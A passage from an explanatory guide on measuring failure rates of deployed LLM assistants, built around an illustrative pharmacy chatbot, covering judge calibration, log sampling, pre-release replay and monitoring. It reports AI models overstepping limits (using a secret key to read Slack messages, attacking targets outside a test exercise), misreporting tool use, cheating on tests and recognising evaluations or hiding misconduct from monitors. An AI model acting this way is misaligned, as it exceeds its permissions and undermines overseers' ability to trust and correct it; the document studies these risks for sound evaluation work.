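The number of labels a team needs depends heavily on the situation. In one example, about 200 labels were enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge recognised 70% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, and it passed 30% of all answers, as it would if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the judge had passed half the answers, 200 labels would have given an interval about 21 points wide.

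They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between correct and incorrect answers after a small pilot. For the pharmacy, the rule would put about 95% of the labels on acceptable conversations. That split is sensible for estimating the failure rate, but a team that wants to know how many failures its judge misses still needs plenty of unsafe cases.

#### When people alone do better

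A team that can afford human labels could also skip the judge and calculate the failure rate from the labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when this gives a more precise estimate. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, human labels alone were more precise than correction with any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, correction was already more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

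When failures are rare, using human labels alone is much more likely to be the better choice. At a failure rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's specificity would have to be above about 99.6% for its corrected scores to do better than human labels alone, even if it read an unlimited number of conversations.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample of the conversations, and the team uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to adjust the result:

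estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the rest − flagged share in the sample)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the judge's scores get in the estimate. At 0, they have no effect. The original method always uses 1, while a later version calculates the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Suppose pharmacists read 1,000 random conversations out of the 10,000 and find five unsafe ones. The judge has flagged 24 of that sample (2.4%) and 2.44% of the rest. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.5% + 0.04% = 0.54%. For this judge the best λ is about 0.17, which gives 0.51%. The margins differ much more than the estimates:

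| Method, using the same 1,000 random human labels | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.9 |
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.40 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the two versions of prediction-powered inference are more precise than correction whenever the labelled cases are a random sample and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. In their tests on three Chatbot Arena comparisons, with about 40 to 50 human labels for each, correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, while the version with the best λ gave intervals of 27 to 30 points.

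For the pharmacy, though, even the best version is barely more precise than human labels alone. Kim (2026) explains why in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The number of human labels a judge can save depends on R², the square of the correlation between its verdicts and people's. With a judge, matching the precision of n human labels still takes at least n × (1 − R²) human labels, however many conversations the judge reads. The pharmacy's judge has an R² of only about 0.16 because most of its flags are false alarms, so matching 1,000 human labels would take about 840. If 30% of conversations were unsafe, the same judge would have an R² of about 0.80, and 200 labels might be enough.

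More elaborate statistical methods help a little when human labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's errors together, but restricts those errors to ranges that the human labels support. This prevents implausible results but adds some bias. The method reduced the average squared error by up to 9% compared with other simple methods, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

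### When the labelled cases differ from the conversations

The researchers disagree about which method to trust when the calibration set isn't a random sample of what the team wants to measure. It often isn't, because teams collect unsafe cases on purpose and reuse old labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues argue for correcting the judge's scores using its error rates. This method relies only on the error rates for unsafe and acceptable cases, so the proportion of each in the calibration set doesn't matter. Prediction-powered inference relies on the average gap between human and judge verdicts, which changes with that proportion.

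The pharmacy's calibration set of 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable cases shows the problem. The judge flags 90 of the unsafe cases and two of the acceptable ones, 92 in total, while people fail 100. The judge's shortfall is eight cases out of 200, or four percentage points. With λ at 1, prediction-powered inference adds those four points to the judge's 2.44% flag rate and gives a failure rate of 6.44%. The correction formula still gives 0.5%, although its margin of error is wide.

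Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't contradict this, because they assume a random sample and leave other cases to future work. But correction has a weakness too, because it is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of cases. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable test cases but 3% of acceptable live conversations, perhaps because customers write less clearly than testers, the corrected failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.6%.

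Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a public benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but correcting the judge's scores with one calibration set for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by that quantity, so a small value magnifies every error.

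Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 15 points ahead, but its interval also excluded the true difference. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied, and a check found no clear difference in how well the judge graded them. Even so, using one calibration set for both models put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

Fiedler studied accuracy on benchmark questions with fairly weak judges, so errors this large may be unusual, but the underlying problem isn't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of answers could violate their assumption.

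| What differs between the labelled cases and the conversations | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the labelled cases are a random sample | Valid, but least precise | Valid and more precise |
| Only the share of failures | Valid | Biased |
| How often the judge makes each kind of mistake | Biased | Biased |

A team that can label a fresh random sample should do that and use prediction-powered inference, or the labels alone if failures are rare. Correction is useful when the team has to reuse a calibration set with a different share of failures and has good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed.

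*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends labelling a small sample from every new version of a system, even if the prompts stay the same, and testing whether the calibrated scores match the labels on average. If they don't match, the team should recalibrate or decline to report a rate. The experiments used GPT-5 instead of human labellers, so they don't show how well the check works with human labels. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, and a small sample may contain no unsafe answers.

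### Reading the flags and a sample of the rest

When failures are rare, an LLM judge is most useful for deciding which cases people should read. Kim recommends a two-stage design in which the judge scores every case and people then label a subset. The team sets each case's chance of selection in advance, and this chance can differ between groups. To estimate the total number of failures, the team weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided the human labels are right.

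The pharmacy could have people read all 244 flagged conversations and a random 500 of the 9,756 unflagged ones. At two minutes each, that takes about 25 hours. The readers confirm 45 unsafe conversations among the flags. If they had read 744 conversations chosen at random instead, they would have found about four unsafe ones.

People label a sample of the unflagged conversations to find unsafe ones that the judge missed. In this example the judge missed five, and there is about a 77% chance that a sample of 500 contains none of them. If the sample is clean, the usual calculation for clean samples shows that the failure rate among unflagged conversations is probably below 0.6%. That limit still allows for about 58 unsafe conversations among the 9,756 unflagged ones, which is more than the judge caught.

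| | 744 conversations at random | All 244 flagged and 500 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations found | About 4 | 45 |
| Plausible total among the 10,000 | 15 to 137 | 45 to 103 |

The two-stage review gives the team more than ten times as many failures to study and fix, and a narrower range for the total number of unsafe conversations. But it leaves a lot of uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity. The team can't rule out a total of 103 unsafe conversations, which would make the sensitivity only 44%.

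Each unflagged conversation in the sample stands for about 20, so if the pharmacist judged just one of them unsafe, the estimated total of unsafe conversations would rise from 45 to about 65. A second pharmacist should check any such verdict before the team relies on it.

To lower the bound on missed failures to about 0.1% of conversations, people would have to read about 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. The pharmacy could spread that over six monthly reviews of 500, as long as the assistant, the judge and the customers' questions stayed much the same.

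It could also choose the unflagged conversations more carefully. Kim finds that human labels help more where the judge predicts people's verdicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the best split of labels between two groups needed 94 human reviews, while a poor split needed 195 for the same precision.

At the pharmacy, about 936 of the unflagged conversations concern doses. If the team used all 500 readings on those and found nothing unsafe, it could conclude that the judge had probably missed fewer than six unsafe conversations about doses. It would learn nothing about the other 8,820, where a customer might have asked about side effects and received a dangerous dose as an aside. Reading 400 of the dose conversations and 100 of the others would be a reasonable compromise.

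## Testing on real conversations before and after release

Once an assistant has customers, its logs are the most realistic test material its team can get. They contain misspellings and half-explained problems that people rarely think to write into a test case, and they record how often each kind occurs in real use. The conclusions the team can draw from the logs depend on how it picks conversations and which ones it is allowed to read.

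### Choosing which conversations to read

To estimate a failure rate, the team needs a random sample, which a program can draw from the month's log.

The team also has to decide whether to sample conversations or answers. Suppose the pharmacy's average conversation contains four answers, and each unsafe conversation contains one unsafe answer. A failure rate of 0.5% of conversations is then 0.125% of answers. Sampling answers at random also favors long conversations, because a conversation with ten answers has ten chances of being selected. Either unit works if the team states which one it used and doesn't compare rates per conversation with rates per answer.

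To find faults, the team should look where it expects them, such as conversations in which the customer asked the same thing twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes test sets built from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The company warns that the error rates on these sets don't represent average use.

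Such a set can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the pharmacy collects 100 conversations in which the assistant gave unsafe advice, and the assistant fails on each of them about half the time. If the team replays them with an identical copy of the assistant, about 50 will pass. The copy appears to have halved the failures only because the team picked conversations in which the original happened to fail.

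User complaints are even more biased. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The number of complaints can also rise because the website now has a bigger complaint button. Each complaint is worth investigating, but the total is a poor measure of the failure rate.

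### Consent and privacy

A team can sample only the conversations it has permission to use, and the people who give permission may differ from those who don't. Suppose customers allow the pharmacy to review 70,000 of the month's conversations, including 280 of the 500 unsafe ones. A random sample of these, however large, would point to a failure rate of about 0.4%. The rate among the other 30,000 is 0.73%, perhaps because people with sensitive conditions are more likely to refuse.

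Removing names and account numbers doesn't make a conversation anonymous. A message about a seven-year-old with a rare kidney disease might identify a family in a small town. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of someone's activities can help identify them. They also cite research on public chat logs, which found that software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive material.

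One way to protect privacy is to report only patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic's tool Clio does. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, according to Rao and colleagues. The pharmacy could use such a tool to learn that questions about fever syrup had doubled. A pharmacist or a program would still have to read the doses in individual answers to find out whether they were safe.

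### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A sample of live data reveals a fault only after customers have met it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to get similar evidence earlier. The method, which the company announced in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
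2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of failure, have an LLM judge grade the answers, and use the share that fail as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of real answers in the same way and compare the results.

The team at the pharmacy might take a real conversation in which a father describes his daughter's fever and then asks, "So how much can she have?" They remove the old assistant's reply and have the new version answer the same question, which saves them from having to write a realistic conversation themselves.

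The replay stops after one answer, so it doesn't show how the customer would have responded. The earlier messages also reflect the old assistant's habits. If it always asked for the child's age, many of the saved conversations will include the age. A new version that never asks would still do well on these, so the forecast would be too low. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and did not get meaningfully better estimates, but those experiments were preliminary.

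The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held between August 2025 and March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Software removed identifying details before the conversations were used.

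The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concerned dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't.

#### When the team fixed its forecasts

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they applied the method retrospectively.

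### How accurate the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the company's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously caused failures. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases:

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
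|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. For large changes, the simulation did clearly better, but the gap of five cases is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts, and the simulation got all four right.

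Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some failures are always far more common than others, so anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted much of the pattern.

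For this reason, the most demanding comparison is with a forecast that nothing will change. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how the two compared (all rates are per 100,000 answers):

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
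| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. On the preregistered measure, which gives more weight to common failures, it did slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The study therefore gives no evidence that the simulation is more accurate overall.

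Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had moved at least 1.5-fold, coming closer than a forecast of no change in eight of 11 cases. But selecting those cases favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of them. The selection also can't be made before release, when nobody knows which rates will move.

The comparison with challenging prompts is also weaker than one of the registered results suggests. With the April forecasts, the simulation was closer than the challenging prompts for eight of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.006). The researchers then found and reported a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the challenging prompts. Correcting it reduced this to six of nine (p = 0.047). They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

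#### The 21-fold miss

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear. Instead, it became three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the prompts and the model now matched those in real use, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation used a different system from the product to generate answers. They have since changed that system, but only new forecasts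 can show whether the change worked.

Timing adds further error. Failure rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they changed between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but comparing a single week before a release with a single week after it can still mislead.

#### New kinds of failure

The simulation is also meant to reveal failures that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an automated search of simulated answers would have caught it before release. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so the evidence that the search works comes from one fairly common failure.

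For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. This assumes that the search catches every kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample, which they have not tested.

#### One company's judge

OpenAI ran this study on its own models and private data, with its own model as the judge, so outsiders can't repeat it. The same judge graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if it missed half of all hateful answers, it would do so both before and after release. The forecast could then look accurate even though both numbers were half the true rate.

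False alarms also matter when rates are this low. The judge flagged 4.6 answers per 100,000 for extremism, so one false alarm in every 50,000 answers would account for nearly half of those flags. The company had validated its judges for earlier safety reports, but the results are best read as forecasts of what the judge would flag.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A replayed conversation should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented one, because a real person wrote the user's side. To check for evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee it. The table includes three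 of the six groups of standard tests:

| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat for a better score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
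| SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model classified 99 to 100% of transcripts from all six groups as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests largely came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results are good evidence that replayed chats look like real ones. They don't show that a replayed random sample looks more realistic than hand-picked real prompts, because the comparison left out the challenging prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its other evaluations also come from real use and don't have the problem of looking artificial.

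### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their results depend on files and services that change all the time. If a team gave an unreleased agent access to the live systems, the agent could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and used the results to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The imitating model could look up what had happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and read network services without changing them.

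A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge mistakenly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the imitator against this type of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might find the simulated continuations easier to spot.

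The pharmacy would need something similar for the tool that looks up prescriptions. For a replayed question from March, the tool should return the prescription record as it stood in March, and the new assistant must not be able to order a refill.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The company used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour. Level 3 misbehaviour is something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

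Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Lower-level flags also fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra received more flags for searching for login credentials. The difference in serious flags is too large to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons for caution.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% comes from a mix of models, so it doesn't show how often Astra's reasoning would show this awareness in real use. Still, the close match between real and simulated conversations for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models working as agents. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Tasks in which a model mentioned a test therefore can't alone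 explain the difference, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading each model's reasoning, and according to the same safety report, Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misconduct that the monitor missed. The company does not report comparing this forecast with Astra's behaviour after release. A similar comparison made the GPT-5.4 study informative.

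### Repeating the method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use a company's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their chats released with identifying details removed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

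The old conversations predicted failure rates better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report that for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from these conversations were off by 2.4-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a close choice between models.

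It did worst on the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as misstating what a tool had returned. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. A few extreme errors probably explain much of that figure, because Williams and colleagues, who used fewer models and adjusted for very small counts, found an average error of only 2.5-fold across the nine kinds of misbehaviour. Some weakness on agents' work is still to be expected, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

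Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the judge's average error for misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag anything it considered misaligned. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the rankings may agree because both methods measure general quality more than the dangerous behaviour that Petri targets.

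They also admit that an OpenAI judge may be biased when it grades OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was another OpenAI model, so it could share the bias. A judge from a different company would have been a better check.

Before launch, the pharmacy has no logs of its own, so the team could fall back on a public collection, searching WildChat for questions about medicines and replaying them. These questions would show how people asked ChatGPT about medicines a few years ago, but they would still be closer to what real customers ask than questions the team made up.

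### Why a failure once in ten million conversations escapes

A replay can reveal only the failures that its sample triggers. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. For a 95% chance, the team would need to replay about 30 million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

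At the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations a month, a one-in-ten-million failure would happen about once every eight years. A product with a billion conversations a month would have 100 such failures every month. If each one helped somebody build a weapon, the result would be a disaster that the simulation had almost no chance of predicting. Importance sampling could detect rarer failures with the same sample size, but not failures that no past conversation would provoke.

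Replaying old conversations can't test how an assistant handles new features. If a pharmacy starts letting customers upload photos of their medicine boxes, the old logs contain no photos, so the replay can't show whether the assistant misreads a label. The logs also don't contain attacks that people develop later.

Stress tests, which put a system in situations chosen to make it fail, are still necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't cover internet use, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A random sample of ordinary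 coding tasks probably wouldn't include that situation.

But Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Stress tests can also exaggerate an improvement. In one of the company's own tests, models working on extremely difficult hacking problems could cheat by attacking a service planted nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. In the replay of ordinary tasks, serious flags fell by only about half from Sol to Astra. The replayed tasks contained many different temptations, rather than the single one posed by the planted service.

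### Monitoring after release

A failure rate measured at launch goes out of date, even if nobody changes the assistant. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating monitoring as a statistical problem. As the system and its users change, the team monitoring the system keeps estimating the risk that it breaks a stated requirement, and reports how uncertain the estimate is.

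Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. In the earlier illustration, 2,000 of the pharmacy's monthly conversations concern children's medicines, and a quarter of those are unsafe. If a winter flu outbreak doubles that number to 4,000 while the monthly total stays the same, the overall failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. Twice as many families receive bad advice, even though the assistant is no worse than before. The team can recognise this kind of change only if it records the topic of each conversation and reports a failure rate for each topic.

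The people who use the product can change too. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that whether the users are, for example, children or doctors "changes the stakes". Staff at a care home might start asking the pharmacy assistant about residents who take eight medicines each, although the team designed it for people buying cough syrup. Suppliers can also add features or change models, sometimes faster than their customers can test the changes.

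Monitoring is also difficult because correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The pharmacy will rarely hear whether a customer who took too much syrup became ill, so it has to rely on pharmacists' judgements of the advice.

A small random sample is poor at detecting changes in the failure rate. Among 598 conversations, a doubling of the rate from 0.5% to 1% would raise the expected number of failures only from three to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two-stage review, in which an LLM judge screens 10,000 conversations and pharmacists read every one it flags, is much better at detecting change. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the same doubling would raise the number of confirmed failures from about 45 to about 90.

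Companies whose agents can do serious damage may need to monitor more than a sample. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI says it monitors all of the system's tool use for misaligned behaviour. Inside the company, alerts go to people who can stop the work.

### How often to check the judge again

An alarm that depends on a judge is reliable only while the judge's accuracy stays the same. Some changes are easy to notice. If the pharmacy judge's specificity fell from 98% to 97%, the number of flags in 10,000 conversations would rise from 244 to about 344, and the pharmacists would complain about the extra false alarms.

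A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see. Suppose an update to the judge's model reduces the share of failures it catches from 90% to 60%. The total number of flags falls only from 244 to 229, well within normal variation. Confirmed failures fall from 45 to 30, so the assistant appears safer in the monthly report.

The team can catch this by rerunning the judge on conversations that pharmacists have already labeled unsafe. If it caught 53 out of 59 last month and catches 35 this month, the judge has changed, because the conversations are the same. This test doesn't show whether customers have started asking questions that lead the judge to make mistakes. The team needs human labels on new conversations to find that out.

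There is no agreed interval for either check. Rao and colleagues list the timing of monitoring as an open question, and one of their participants wondered whether events or the calendar should determine it, or "maybe both". Both make sense for the pharmacy. The team should rerun the stored cases whenever someone changes the judge's model or instructions, and also every month, in case a supplier changes the model without announcing it. It should collect new labels after every major change to the assistant, and also at regular intervals, because customers' habits can change unnoticed. Pharmacists already read all the flags and 500 unflagged conversations in the monthly review, so their verdicts can serve as the new labels without extra labeling work.

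## Acting on the results and judging a claim of safety

A team can sample its conversations properly and score them carefully, yet still not change the product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose team measured groundedness (whether answers are supported by the retrieved documents). She had asked her colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

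### Why a measured failure rate often changes nothing

The researchers call this problem, when teams collect evaluation data but can't turn it into improvements, the "results-actionability gap". It affected 17 of the 19 interviewees, and the researchers trace it to two causes.

Some results are too vague to act on. For example, the team behind a training chatbot couldn't tell from a complaint that it seemed patronising whether to change its tone, the persona in its instructions or the length of its answers.

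Other results are precise but have too many possible explanations. One data scientist said the fault could lie in a combination of six parts, and that finding it took a separate set of tests.

The groundedness story suggests another cause. Even if the team had known exactly why its product scored 0.5, it would not have known whether to act, because nobody had decided which scores were too low. The pharmacy team has both problems if it knows only that the assistant fails in 0.5% of conversations, because it can't tell from that rate what to fix or whether to keep the assistant running in the meantime.

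Some teams respond by starting over, which one interviewee sometimes found easier than working out what to change. Others release the product with known faults that they never revisit.

### Remedies from teams that coped better

The researchers suggest three remedies, which they draw from the more successful teams and from earlier research:

- **Plan the response along with the test.** For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could change. For the pharmacy's search step, the failure might be fetching the adult leaflet for a child, and the change might be adding the child's age to the search.
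- **Keep a shared log and discuss it.** Some teams met for 30 minutes a week to update their criteria. They also asked experts to explain why an answer was wrong, instead of only marking it wrong.
- **Change one thing at a time.** The team records each change, its date, its effect and whether they kept it.

The choice of measure matters too. One data scientist picked only measures whose results he could improve. At the pharmacy, a list of broken rules, with the leaflet page used for each answer, would be more useful than a pass rate alone.

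The evidence for these remedies is weak. It consists of what a few people said had worked for them, and van der Maden and colleagues did not compare teams that used the remedies with teams that didn't. Changing one thing at a time has the best independent justification, because a team that changes several things at once can't tell which one made the difference.

### Tracing one overdose to its cause

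Suppose the monthly review finds a conversation in which a mother says her son is seven and the assistant recommends 10 ml of fever syrup, twice the permitted dose. A pharmacist should first confirm that the answer is wrong. IMDA notes that a bad test result sometimes comes from a faulty LLM judge, in which case the product doesn't need fixing.

The team then replays the conversation 20 times without changing anything, to learn how often it fails. After that, they change one component, replay it 20 more times, and put the component back before changing the next. The results here are illustrative:

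| What the team changes | Unsafe answers in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Search step: a person supplies the correct leaflet page | 1 |
| Instructions: "check the patient's age before giving a dose" | 11 |
| Model: another model with the same instructions and search results | 10 |

Only the correct leaflet page makes a clear difference. The drops from 12 to 11 and 10 could easily be chance. The team now knows to look at the search step. The search log might show that the adult page was fetched because the mother wrote "my son" and never "child".

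If the correct page had made no difference, the fault would more likely have been in the instructions or the model. IMDA compares the two cases to an open-book exam, where a student may fail to find the right chapter or find it but misread it.

Changing one component at a time can miss a fault that takes two changes to fix. With six components and one alternative for each, testing single changes takes seven rounds of replays, including one with nothing changed, while testing every combination takes 64. A sensible compromise is to try pairs only if no single change helps, which adds 15 rounds.

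If the conversation fails only once in 200 replays, the team would need about 600 clean replays after a change to be confident that the change had worked. The team may do better to collect similar conversations that fail more often and trace those.

### Matching rigour to the stakes

To match the number of test cases to the stakes, a team can start from a simple comparison. A product does more good than harm only if:

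failure rate × harm per failure < benefit per use

Suppose the pharmacists estimate that one unsafe conversation in 50 leads to an injury, and that an injury costs $10,000 on average, including treatment and compensation. An unsafe conversation therefore costs $200 on average. If each conversation saves the chain $0.60 in staff time, the assistant breaks even at a failure rate of 0.60 ÷ 200 = 0.3%. These figures and the other costs in this example are illustrative.

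By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.3% takes at least 1,000 random conversations without a failure. In general:

minimum number of clean cases ≈ 3 × harm per failure ÷ benefit per use

A pharmacist paid $60 an hour can read 1,000 conversations, at two minutes each, for $2,000. That is far less than the $100,000 of harm that 500 unsafe conversations would cause each month. For a tool that suggests team names, a bad suggestion might waste ten cents of somebody's time and a good one might save five cents. The formula then gives six cases, so ad hoc probing is enough.

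Estimating the harm is the hard part. The pharmacy assistant has all the features that IMDA says make failures more serious, including vulnerable users, a public audience and connections to other systems. It also has all those that make failures more likely, such as open-ended questions, little human oversight, and more output than anyone can review.

IMDA also suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is a reasonable start, but even if the prompts were a random sample of real use, the failure rate could still be 1.5% after 200 clean answers, five times the pharmacy's break-even rate. The same guide incorrectly gives about 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure would be about 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

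### Deciding beforehand what each result will mean

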